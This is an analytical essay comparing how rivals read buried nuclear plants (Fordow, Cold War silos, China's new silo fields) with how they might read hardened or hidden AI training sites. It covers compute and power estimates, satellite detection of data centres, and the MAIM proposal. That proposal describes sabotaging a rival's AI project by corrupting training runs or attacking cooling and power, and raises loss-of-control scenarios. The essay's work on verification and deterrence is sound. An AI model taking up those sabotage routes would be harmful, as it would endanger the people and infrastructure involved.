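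### June 2025

On 25 March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told a Senate committee that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Khamenei had not authorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. In their Annual Threat Assessment, US intelligence agencies also judged that pressure on him to restart it had probably grown. Gabbard told the committee that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was at its highest level and unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons.

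When Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran had recently taken steps towards turning its uranium into weapons and could have a bomb within a year, perhaps within months. CNN reported days later that American intelligence agencies thought Iran was up to three years from being able to produce a weapon and deliver it to a target. When reporters reminded President Trump of Gabbard's testimony, he answered, "I don't care what she said", and insisted that Iran had been very close to a bomb.

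Gabbard then said that Iran could make a weapon within weeks or months if it decided to, which was compatible with her earlier testimony that it hadn't decided. On 22 June, hours after American aircraft bombed Fordow, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told CBS that whether Khamenei had ordered a weapon was "irrelevant". He said Iran had everything it needed and asked why it would bury things in a mountain or enrich uranium to 60 percent.

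Some of this fits the selective attention thesis. Trump and Netanyahu had distrusted Iran for years, and they set aside an assessment that didn't match their expectations. Vivid evidence had also played a part in 2018. That April, Netanyahu presented the Iranian nuclear archive on television, standing beside shelves of binders and cases of discs. Trump cited the documents eight days later when he took the United States out of the 2015 nuclear agreement.

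The intelligence agencies, however, did not behave as the thesis predicts. They had measured Iran's uranium stockpile but did not infer from it that Iran had decided to build a bomb, whereas the political leaders did infer Iran's intentions from the stockpile. The agencies may have learned caution from their mistake over Iraq. They may also have had better sources on Khamenei's thinking than their predecessors had on the Kremlin's, but outsiders can't check this.

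The evidence for 2025 is also much thinner than Yarhi-Milo's. She could read cabinet minutes and private letters, while most of what is known about June 2025 comes from public statements by politicians defending a war, who had reason to sound more certain than they were.

### The case for the leaders' reading

One can accept everything Gabbard told the Senate and still defend Trump and Netanyahu. She had reported whether Khamenei had ordered a weapon, but they had to worry about whether he would order one later and whether anyone would find out in time.

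By mid-May 2025 Iran had about 409 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to the IAEA. By the earlier calculation for Pickaxe Mountain, one cascade of its advanced centrifuges could have turned part of that stock into enough material for a bomb in less than two weeks. A report that Khamenei had not decided to build a weapon could therefore go out of date quickly. If, to use invented numbers, there was a 20 percent chance that he would order a weapon within a year and a 50 percent chance that the agencies would learn of the order too late, a president who fully believed Gabbard's testimony would still have faced a 10 percent chance of Iran getting a bomb without useful warning.

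Intelligence agencies and diplomats had missed such decisions before. Fuhrmann cites a July 1972 telegram in which the State Department saw no evidence that India had decided to conduct a nuclear test. India conducted one less than two years later. American inspectors had also missed the separation plant at Dimona.

There were also recent reasons for concern. The New York Times reported in February 2025 that American intelligence believed Iranian scientists were exploring a faster, cruder route to a weapon. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, after years of unanswered questions about uranium traces at undeclared sites.

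Rubio's question about 60 percent uranium was a much better test of Iran's intent than his question about the mountain. Two decades of threats are enough to explain burying a facility, but not enriching uranium to a level with hardly any civilian use. A government is much more likely to do that if it wants at least the option of a weapon. The best innocent explanation is that Iran wanted bargaining power, since it began enriching to 60 percent in April 2021, days after sabotage at Natanz and during talks on reviving the 2015 agreement.

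This is a good case for fearing what Iran might do next, and a reasonable one for thinking it wanted the option of a bomb. It doesn't support Netanyahu's claim that Iran was already turning its uranium into weapons. The fortnight also covers only enrichment. Building a usable weapon would have taken longer, giving the agencies more time to notice.

Whether the danger justified bombing also depends on whether an attack would make Khamenei more likely to order a weapon. The New York Times reported on 19 June that American intelligence officials expected Iran's leaders to move towards a bomb if the United States struck Fordow. If a strike raised the chance of such an order from 20 to 40 percent, it would make the United States safer only if it also cut Iran's chance of carrying out the order by more than half.

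## Why did hardened missile silos calm rivals when buried enrichment plants alarmed them?

A government that bombs a nuclear plant is trying to stop its rival from getting a weapon. By the 1970s it was too late for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop each other this way. Each kept a thousand or more long-range missiles in silos, which were concrete shafts in the ground with heavy lids, and each worked to make its silos harder to destroy. Some American strategists welcomed the stronger silos on both sides because they thought a missile that could survive an attack was less dangerous than one that could not.

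### Striking second

The best-known version of the argument comes from Wohlstetter (1958), a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, he argued that only weapons able to survive an attack can deter it. He distinguished the ability to strike first from the ability to strike back after being attacked, and thought most commentators confused the two by simply counting bombs.

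One journalist claimed that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers were kept in very strong shelters at ten separate sites, each would have about one chance in a million of surviving the attack aimed at it.

Thomas Schelling compared two countries that could each destroy the other's weapons to gunfighters in a Western. Whoever shoots first lives, so neither dares to wait. If both countries' weapons can survive an attack, neither protects itself by striking first, so both can wait.

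Being able to wait matters most when something goes wrong. Arms control scholar Morton Halperin gave an example in the 1961 news report *Necessity of First Strike Increases Threat*. Suppose country B fires a weapon by accident and country A knows it was an accident. B will probably still expect A to retaliate, so it will attack before A can. A can foresee this, so it has to attack too. Halperin's remedy was weapons that can survive an attack and don't need to be fired quickly.

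Halperin and the economist Thomas Schelling developed this idea in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which treats arms control as a form of cooperation between potential enemies. Neither side wants a war started in panic, so each gains if the other's weapons are safe from attack. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, Schelling (1960) argued that a stabilising force should be able to wait without being destroyed and should gain little from a surprise attack of its own. He concluded that weapons able to hit cities but not the enemy's missiles could be more stabilising, however inhumane.

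On this view, leaving missiles exposed is the suspicious choice. In the late 1950s the United States planned to put Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe, apparently without bomb-resistant shelters. Wohlstetter pointed out that such missiles could do little after a Soviet attack but would be very useful for a surprise attack on the Soviet Union. They would therefore suggest an intention to strike first, "erroneously to be sure in the case of the democracies". He was confident of his own side's motives, but a Soviet analyst could judge those motives only by the missiles.

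### How many missiles survive?

Suppose a country has 1,000 silos and an attacker aims two warheads at each. If each warhead has a 0.8 chance of destroying its target, a silo's chance of surviving both is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, so about 40 missiles survive. If hardening cuts each warhead's chance to 0.3, a silo's chance of surviving rises to 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, and about 490 missiles survive. The attacker would then need nine warheads per silo, or 9,000 instead of 2,000, to reduce the survivors to about 40.

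This calculation assumes that the two warheads succeed or fail independently. If the attacker has underestimated the concrete, both will probably fail for the same reason. An attacker who thinks that kill probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 are equally likely expects 265 silos to survive on average, but will face either about 40 or about 490. That is a frightening gamble, but Wohlstetter warned defenders against taking comfort in it, because an attacker may know the accuracy of its own missiles much better than the defender does.

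Survival is also only one of six requirements Wohlstetter lists. A force must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences and destroy targets that may themselves have shelters. If half of the surviving missiles failed at a later step, 20 out of 40 would hit their targets, or 245 out of 490. Twenty hydrogen bombs on cities would be a catastrophe, but a leader who already expected an attack might risk it, and would be much less likely to risk 245.

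### Protecting a weapon and protecting a factory

An enrichment plant can't retaliate. Putting it under a mountain therefore has a different effect on a rival who is thinking of attacking.

| | Missile silos in the 1970s | A buried enrichment plant in a state without the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| What hardening protects | Finished weapons that rivals have already counted | The means of making weapons |
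| What rivals know | Where the silos are and how many there are | Sometimes nothing until someone exposes the plant |
| Effect on a rival's reasons to strike first | Weaker, because more missiles survive to retaliate | Stronger while the plant is unfinished, because an attack will be harder later |
| Effect on the balance of power | Small, since each side has about a thousand already | Large, if the plant leads to a first bomb |

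Burying an enrichment plant gives rivals a reason to attack before the work is complete. Suppose an air raid has an 80 percent chance of destroying the plant today but will have only a 20 percent chance once the tunnels are finished. A government that waits gives up most of its chance of stopping the plant. Ehud Barak, Israel's defence minister when Fordow was coming into operation, warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity" in which bombing would no longer work. Hardening a silo creates a similar deadline in principle, but an attacker who strikes before it still faces the missiles that are already protected.

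Rivals can tolerate not knowing where weapons are if they can count them. Missile submarines hide for months at a time, yet strategists regard them as the most stabilising nuclear weapons. Wohlstetter praised the Polaris submarine because it was mobile and concealed. But rivals could count submarines in port and under construction, and the first agreement to limit them capped the Soviet Union at 62 modern boats and 950 launch tubes. The submarines' location on a given day was secret, whereas Iran had hidden the Fordow plant's existence.

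### Sudden shifts in power

Political scientists have long seen a rapid change in the balance of power as a cause of preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) pointed out that most large and rapid shifts come from a decision to invest in weapons, which a rival can try to deter. In the paper's model, peace prevails if the rival can see the decision perfectly, because the threat of attack makes the investment pointless. If the rival can't see it, the investor may hope to finish the weapon before the rival can act. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

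A much simpler game, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. A weapon would be worth 50 to its builder and cost 10 to make. A neighbour would lose 100 if the weapon were built, but could attack to prevent this and lose 20 instead.

If the neighbour can see the work begin, it will attack, because 20 is less than 100. The builder knows this and doesn't start, so there is no war. If the neighbour can't see the work, there is no settled outcome. If it never attacked, the builder would build, and if it always attacked, it would be bombing a country that had no reason to build.

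In equilibrium, both sides randomise. The neighbour is indifferent between attacking and waiting when the builder has a 20 percent chance of building, since 20 percent of 100 is 20. The builder is indifferent when it has a 20 percent chance of escaping attack, since 20 percent of 50 is 10. The neighbour therefore attacks 80 percent of the time, and four out of five attacks hit a country that was building nothing. If the neighbour lost only 10 by attacking, nine out of ten attacks would hit such a country. These figures are far too pessimistic for real governments, which have some evidence to go on, but they show how poor information can lead to war even when both sides are rational.

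Burial matters in this game even when the neighbour can see everything. If the rock is so thick that an attack has less than a 20 percent chance of stopping the weapon, the neighbour expects to gain less from attacking than the 20 it would lose, and the builder can go ahead in full view. Openness keeps the peace in the game only because the neighbour could act on what it saw. A deep plant is therefore less reassuring than a shallow one with the same inspectors.

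Adding silos to a large arsenal changes both of the neighbour's numbers. A hundred more missiles do much less harm to a country that already faces a thousand, and the loss from attacking a nuclear power is far greater than 20. The neighbour therefore has no reason to attack, even if the new silos come as a surprise.

Finished weapons can cause as much alarm as an enrichment plant if they arrive suddenly. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was secretly installing missiles in Cuba. The missiles stood on open launch sites close to their targets, much like the exposed missiles that worried Wohlstetter, and would have greatly increased the number of Soviet missiles able to reach American cities. President Kennedy blockaded the island, and the two countries came close to war.

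### Hardening in full view

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreements, known as SALT I. One of these, the Interim Agreement, barred both sides from starting new silos for long-range missiles after 1 July 1972. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", mainly spy satellites, or impede them through deliberate concealment. These promises did not require either side to change its construction practices, so both could go on strengthening their silos as long as they did not hide them.

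Moscow soon complained that the Americans were breaking this rule. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) reprints a State Department report on the dispute. American crews had put small shelters over silos since 1962 to protect them from the weather. In 1973, when they began modernising and hardening the Minuteman silos, they switched to prefabricated covers of about 2,700 square feet. Four to twelve silos were covered at any time, each for ten days to four weeks.

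The United States had put covers over about one percent of its thousand Minuteman silos, and Soviet officials said these could count as deliberate concealment. Washington answered that the covers were only protection from the weather, but in 1977 it cut their size by almost half. *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics*, a press report, says Moscow then dropped the matter, but the State Department's account shows that the Soviets said the smaller covers still obstructed their satellites. In November 1978 they objected to the covers again, because they made it harder to tell Minuteman II silos, whose missiles carried one warhead, from Minuteman III silos, whose missiles carried several. The United States stopped using the covers in May 1979, and the two sides wrote a ban on them into the next treaty, SALT II.

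American officials had similar complaints. In 1973 they noticed silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile bases, which would have broken the agreement if they were for missiles. The Soviets said they were hardened launch-control posts. American analysts came to agree as more intelligence arrived, and Washington closed the question in early 1977. Also in 1977, the Americans objected to a large net over a test silo. The Soviets denied that the agreement applied but later removed the net.

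As with the tunnels at Kumchang-ri, analysts could see the mysterious silos but could not tell what they were for. This time nobody had to offer anything in return for a visit or threaten war, because the two governments could discuss such questions privately in a permanent body, the Standing Consultative Commission. They could also take four years to reach an answer, since a few extra missiles would not have changed much.

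### When silos caused alarm

Silos did not always calm people, even during the Cold War. James Schlesinger, the US defence secretary from 1973 to 1975, feared that improved Soviet missiles would turn American silos into "sitting ducks", according to the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office. He was worried about throw weight, the load that a missile can carry, because a missile with a bigger load can carry more warheads and so attack more silos.

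If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker needs 2,000 missiles to aim two at each of 1,000 silos. Even with a 0.8 chance of success per warhead, the attack destroys only 960 silos, which leaves the attacker worse off than before. If every missile carries ten warheads, the same attack takes only 200 missiles. If those warheads are also accurate, a hardened silo may protect a missile whose main use is to destroy other silos. Such a missile meets Schelling's first condition, because it can survive an attack, but fails the second, because its owner gains from striking first.

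Schlesinger's historians also record that the 656 missiles on American submarines were essentially useless against the Soviet Union's 1,360 silos. Schelling would have considered that a virtue, since those missiles gave Moscow no reason to fire first. Schlesinger wanted to negotiate an end to the imbalance in throw weight, and worried that stability would otherwise decay.

Satellite counts of silos would also understate the number of missiles if a silo could fire more than once. In *Alarming Soviet Developments*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine in 1980, the Republican congressman Robin Beard described an exercise in which Soviet crews practised reloading 25 to 40 silos of the SS-18, their largest missile. Beard saw the exercise as a breach of the spirit of SALT II.

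The latest alarm is over China, where in 2021 independent researchers using commercial satellite images revealed three large silo fields in the northern deserts. Kristensen and colleagues count 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin, mostly about three kilometres apart. Before that, China had only 18 operational silos for long-range missiles, all for an older liquid-fuelled type.

The latest official estimate, in the Pentagon's annual report of December 2025, is that China had "likely loaded more than 100" of the 320 silos, according to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025). In the previous year's report, the Pentagon had said only that China had loaded at least some, as the Federation of American Scientists notes. Kristensen and colleagues found no sign of widespread loading in images from several commercial satellite companies, though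 they accept that it may have happened unseen. They can't reproduce the Pentagon's figure of more than 600 Chinese warheads without assigning up to 160 of them to the new silos.

The Pentagon believes China intends the silos for launch on warning, which means firing after its satellites and radars detect an attack but before the warheads land. That would be nearly the opposite of Halperin's slow-reacting force. It would also suggest China doubts its silos could withstand accurate American warheads. Kristensen and colleagues think the silos may serve several other purposes, including surviving a first strike, getting past missile defences, balancing China's mobile missiles and adding to its prestige. They also point out that the United States and Russia have long kept silo missiles ready to launch on warning and call this stabilising.

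The defensive reading fits the numbers better for now. If all 320 silos held a missile with one warhead, China would still have too few warheads to aim one at each of the roughly 400 American land-based missiles, and none left for the submarines. With three warheads on each missile, it would have 960, enough to seriously threaten the American silos. The Pentagon has said that China appears to be considering silos for its DF-41, a missile that can carry up to three.

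Empty silos can also be useful for defence, like the spare shelters planned for the American MX missile. At two warheads per silo, an attacker who knew which 100 silos held missiles would need 200 warheads, while one who didn't know would need 640 to target them all. China therefore has a reason to keep secret which silos are loaded, but that secrecy leads American planners to assume that more are loaded.

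In April and May 2024 covers appeared over more than 30 of the silos at Yumen. Kristensen and colleagues think China was probably repairing faulty lids, because the covers were too low for loading missiles. The situation resembled that of the American covers in the 1970s, but China has signed no agreement like SALT I, and no commission exists where Washington could ask about the covers. When reporters asked about the December report, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman did not comment directly on the details and accused the United States of seeking a pretext to speed up its own nuclear programme, according to The Edge Singapore.

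### Hardening, openness or parity?

The calm over Soviet silos in the 1970s has three possible explanations: the silos were hardened, an agreement barred hiding them, and the Soviet arsenal roughly equaled the American one. These are hard to separate because all three conditions held at once. China's case makes it possible to separate them, because China has hardened silos but no such agreement, and it has only about 620 warheads to the United States' roughly 3,700.

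The Chinese silos alarm Washington, but no American president has threatened to bomb Yumen as Trump has threatened to bomb Pickaxe Mountain. China's ability to retaliate is therefore enough to protect its silos from preventive attack, even without parity. In 1963 and 1964, before China's first nuclear test, American officials did discuss attacking its nuclear plants, although those plants were not under mountains. China stopped looking like a possible target once it had a force that could hit back.

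Hardening helped preserve the ability to retaliate, so it contributed to the calm, but only because there were weapons to protect. It also made openness safer, since a government can let satellites photograph its missiles if knowing where they are is not enough to destroy them. Silos offered less of this protection as warheads became more accurate, which is one reason both superpowers relied increasingly on submarines.

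Openness kept each superpower from having to guess how fast the other was building. It did little to prevent a preventive attack, which neither had much reason to launch by then. Without similar openness from China, American estimates of its arsenal have varied a good deal. The Pentagon projected in 2022 that China might have about 1,500 warheads by 2035, then left that projection out of its next three reports. Parity probably helped the superpowers, because two governments with similar arsenals could accept limits close to what they already had. China, with a much smaller force, has less to gain from a freeze.

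An enrichment plant in a country without nuclear weapons does not meet the most important of these conditions, because the country has no retaliatory force to protect. Even if Iran had declared Fordow from the start, the plant would have reassured rivals less than a silo would, because it would still have given Iran a route to a first bomb that they were losing the ability to block.

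## Can an AI training site be judged by its size, as Fordow was?

Fordow's critics could compare the plant's separative work with a fixed civilian need, the fuel for a power reactor. AI training also has a unit of work, so an observer who knows roughly what is inside a training site can estimate how long it would take to train a leading model there. That estimate is much weaker evidence of what the builder wants the site for.

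### How long a training run takes

Developers measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. In July 2026, the largest run with an estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Chips never reach their rated speed during training, partly because they wait for data from one another. Utilisation is the share of rated speed they do reach.

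time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

At 35 percent utilisation, 100,000 chips rated at 10^15 operations a second together perform 3.5 × 10^19 operations a second. They would take about 165 days to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's, and 10,000 such chips would take about four and a half years.

Newer figures roughly double both the chip's speed and the size of the run, so the estimated time stays about the same. The rate of 10^15 operations a second is about what Nvidia's H100 chip, which analysts use as a standard unit, achieves with 16-bit numbers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, most leading developers now seem to train with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but quicker to process. At that setting the H100 is rated at 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second. *My picture of the present in AI*, an informal post on the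 forum LessWrong, puts leading models of 2026 at about 10^27 operations, twice the earlier figure.

Power use follows from the number of chips. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. Epoch's method adds 14 percent for other computing equipment, then 20 to 40 percent for cooling and electrical losses. The whole site would need 180 to 210 megawatts, about a fifth of the output of a large nuclear reactor.

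| Chips at the site | Power | Run of 5 × 10^26 | Run of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 18 to 21 MW | 2.3 years | 4.6 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 180 to 210 MW | 84 days | 167 days |
| Equivalent of 1.1 million H100s | Under 2,000 MW, with newer chips | 8 days | 15 days |

The last row is the size that Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, the Grok developer's site in Tennessee, to reach in July 2026.

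The times for 10,000 chips are not forecasts, because no sensible developer would start a run that long. Chips and training methods keep improving, so a developer can finish sooner by waiting to start. Suppose that new chips and better methods together double the site's training speed every year. A developer who waits 20 months and then trains for 17 finishes in a little over three years, rather than the 4.6 years needed with an immediate start. Epoch AI has used a simple model of this kind to estimate the longest sensible run.

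Competitors' training runs also grow in the meantime. Epoch estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued for the 2.3 years that 10,000 H100s need to match Grok 4's run, the largest runs elsewhere would grow about fortyfold.

Twenty-five kilograms of highly enriched uranium is enough for a bomb whatever other countries have, but the amount of computing that should worry a rival depends on what the rival fears. A builder who wants a decisive lead needs a site close in size to the largest in the world. If the rival fears one particular skill, such as finding flaws in its software, the computing required falls as training methods improve. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that any international limit on computing would therefore have to come down over time.

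### No minimum size for a commercial site

AI computing has no minimum useful size, whereas a commercial enrichment plant must be large enough to supply fuel for a reactor. A company can rent out a single chip by the hour, and a site with 10,000 chips can earn money as soon as it opens.

Developers also use the same chips to answer customers' requests (inference), run researchers' experiments and train new models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives one estimate that OpenAI uses 44 percent of its computing for inference. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI computing probably doesn't go to the leading developers' models.

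An observer who finds 10,000 chips in a hidden hall can't argue, as Obama did about Fordow, that the size is inconsistent with a peaceful programme. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. If, hypothetically, ten of them served a secret military project, an observer who suspected every site of that size would be right at most 3 percent of the time.

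Size can still rule out a particular explanation. A builder could not credibly claim that 10,000 H100s were for training a model to match the world's best. Fordow's size similarly made reactor fuel an implausible explanation, but Iran had few other civilian uses to offer, whereas the owner of a data centre has dozens.

Large size is not much better as evidence. In August 2024 the largest AI site in Epoch's records had the computing power of about 80,000 H100s. By March 2026 an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, used by the AI company Anthropic, had reached about 690,000. An observer in 2024 might reasonably have thought that only a government would build a site that big. The record has doubled roughly every seven months.

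Obama also cited Fordow's configuration. The nearest equivalent in a data centre is the network, since chips that train one model together need faster connections than chips that process separate customers' requests. But a commercial operator that sometimes trains models would install fast connections too, and nobody can see them from outside.

### Too small to train a leading model

The table suggests that a hidden site with 10,000 chips could not train a leading model from scratch in any useful time. This resembles the argument that Fordow was too small even for a bomb, and it has a similar weakness. Just as Fordow could have started with low-enriched uranium from Natanz, a small AI site could start with a model already trained elsewhere.

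Further training of an existing model can take very little computing. Aaron Scher and colleagues proposed a treaty in 2025 that, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, would prohibit further training that uses more than 10^23 operations. That limit is one five-thousandth of the computing used to train Grok 4, and ten thousand H100 chips could reach it in about four hours at 35 percent utilisation. By contrast, a builder who already has uranium fuel enriched to 5 percent must still do 29 percent of the enrichment work needed to reach bomb grade.

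Scher and colleagues seem to have chosen a cautious limit, and that limit is not evidence that four hours of further training could turn a commercial model into a weapon. But the comparison shows that the time needed for a full training run is a poor guide to what a small site could contribute. The site's chips could also run a finished model, with no training.

### What outsiders can measure

Outsiders can estimate the capacity of large sites fairly well. Epoch finds them through news reports, company announcements and building permits, then checks satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse.

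Cooling equipment is the most useful feature for estimating a site's power use, because nearly all the electricity a site uses turns into heat that the equipment must remove. At one Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's usual conversions, three gallons a minute remove one cooling ton, or 4,396 watts, of heat, so the listed flow would remove about 212 megawatts.

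Other estimates are rougher. Epoch thinks that 80 percent of its estimates of the supply of computing power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For a site with an estimated 100,000 H100s, an error of that size means a Grok 4 run could take between 60 and 117 days. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that Epoch's method produced estimates of 200 to 500 megawatts for Colossus, an earlier xAI site in Memphis with a published capacity of 300 megawatts. Even so, experts on Fordow differed more widely over the output of a single centrifuge.

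Satellite images can also show that a builder's own account is wrong. Khazna, a company building a data centre in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. The FAS report compares this with a picture from 3 April, in which part of the foundation was still missing. The frame didn't look close to finished until August. Nobody suspects Khazna of deliberate deception, but public announcements can be wrong even about a site that isn't secret.

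These methods reveal little about how a site is used. Ordinary satellite images can't show the chips inside a building or what they are doing. Epoch says it sometimes doesn't know who uses a site even when it has analysed everything else, because the contracts between AI companies and the firms that rent computing to them are often secret.

Chip purchases are another source of evidence, because only a few companies make advanced AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that some developers mostly rent their computing from other companies, so a record of chip sales could show who bought 100,000 chips without showing whose model they were training.

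### Would anyone notice a large undeclared site?

Measuring a known site is easier than finding an unknown one. The FAS report recommends satellite images for following construction, but says they are not well suited to finding data centres from scratch. Epoch's catalogue covered about 45 percent of global AI computing in November 2026, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 78 percent. The rest isn't necessarily hidden, since Epoch concentrates on the largest sites and on the United States, and says that many smaller data centres could add up to a significant share.

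Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders could detect most sites with the computing power of 10,000 H100s or more if nobody tried to hide them. Smaller sites are much harder to detect. They think outsiders could not rule out a deliberately hidden site with the power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the larger size would be difficult to conceal. A site with the power of 100,000 H100s could repeat Grok 4's training run in under three months.

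They acknowledge that their estimate for sites that nobody is hiding depends mainly on one open study of satellite images, which had a small sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, since they can combine satellite images with informants and intercepted messages.

Chip records give a rough upper limit on how many chips could be missing. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. If those chips were as fast as H100s and all in one place, they could complete a Grok 4 training run in about eight days. They are much more likely to be scattered among many ordinary buyers.

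The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic about what governments could achieve together. It estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips if they agreed to try, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The remaining 1.5 percent of 20.2 million would be about 300,000 chips. If they ran at the H100's speed, they could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in four weeks.

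That estimate assumes that both governments order their companies to open their records and admit inspectors. A government judging a rival's undeclared site usually has no such help. The discussion below *Additional research for Plan A*, a companion post, gives a median estimate that a secret project might control the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, before accounting for the chance of detection. The scenario is set later in the decade, when the world would have many more chips, so the figure doesn't estimate what anyone could hide now.

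### Too big and hot to bury

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that leading AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres "so large and heat-emitting that they cannot easily be placed underground". They were defending a proposal that states should deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Such deterrence works only if rivals can find and damage the sites.

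There is a strong physical argument that the largest AI training sites could not easily be buried. A hall with 100,000 H100s would have to get rid of around 200 megawatts of heat, far more than a centrifuge plant of Fordow's size produces. Burying it would mean cutting a much larger space in the rock and still running power in and heat out. But a government might accept a cost that a company would refuse. The argument is weaker for smaller sites, including ones that could do worrying work on an existing model.

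Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, had already raised a different problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He argued that chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable guides to how close a rival is to superintelligence, or AI that surpasses people at nearly every mental task. New algorithms, new model designs and more efficient learning from data may matter as much, and satellites can't detect them. His main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American officials and developers in January 2025 because it cost so much less than comparable American models.

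Arnold also expects progress to come in sudden jumps and to be spread across many laboratories, which would leave rivals little time to notice a breakthrough. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months to years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence. They accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to build superintelligence, not a fault particular to their proposal.

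That may be a fair defence of the proposal, but it doesn't answer Arnold's point about evidence. The rapid growth in training runs suggests that a country with no very large site is unlikely to be leading, so large sites are still worth watching. They show which countries could be training the most advanced models, but not which ones are about to make a breakthrough or whether a particular site has anything to do with it.

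Arnold gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. With centrifuges, the analysts could ask how many reactors the enriched uranium would fuel. A cloud service could use almost any number of chips, so they could not find out whether they were wrong by counting the stockpile more accurately.

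## How would a rival read a hardened or undeclared AI training site?

As far as open sources show, no government has publicly cited the hardening of an AI site as evidence of hostile intent. Strategists who debate how governments should read such a site argue mostly by analogy with nuclear weapons, and their analogies conflict. Much of the debate is about Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a sabotage proposal that Hendrycks and Khoja defend.

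### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state trying to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang headed Scale AI at the time. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

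*Superintelligence Strategy* calls an AI project destabilising if it could upset the balance of power. Its main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors with little human involvement. A rival would fear that the builder might keep control of the result and gain weapons that cancel everyone else's nuclear deterrent, or lose control of it and endanger every country. The paper does not consider data centres that only serve ordinary customers destabilising, and argues that rivals should leave them alone.

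They also describe how a worried state would escalate. It would start with spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly launch cyberattacks on the site's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes would come later, though they think these would probably be unnecessary.

A builder might put its data centres deep underground to escape such attacks, but Hendrycks and colleagues think this would take three to five times as long as normal construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Adding ten times as many chips later would be extremely hard, and rivals could sabotage the project during the years of digging.

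They still worry about hardening, because "rumors alone can spark fears" that a rival is making a bid for dominance. They recommend formal understandings not to fortify AI sites, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They also recommend inspections, and building large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Observers can interpret a remote location in very different ways. In 1960 American analysts counted Dimona's remoteness as evidence of a weapons purpose, whereas under MAIM a remote site would be a sign of restraint. It may be neither, since West Point's Modern War Institute reports that developers plan 67 percent of new American data centres for rural areas, where energy is cheaper.

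### When would hardening confirm hostile intent?

Hendrycks and Khoja give the clearest statement that hardening reveals intent in their later reply to critics. They imagine a rival that ignores demands for transparency, refuses to negotiate and hardens its AI development even after others have begun to escalate. They say other states would then have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions".

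Hardening is only one part of that evidence. "Escalation" here includes sabotage, and a builder whose site has just been sabotaged has good reason to protect it whatever its plans, as Iran had at Pickaxe Mountain. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the refusal of transparency.

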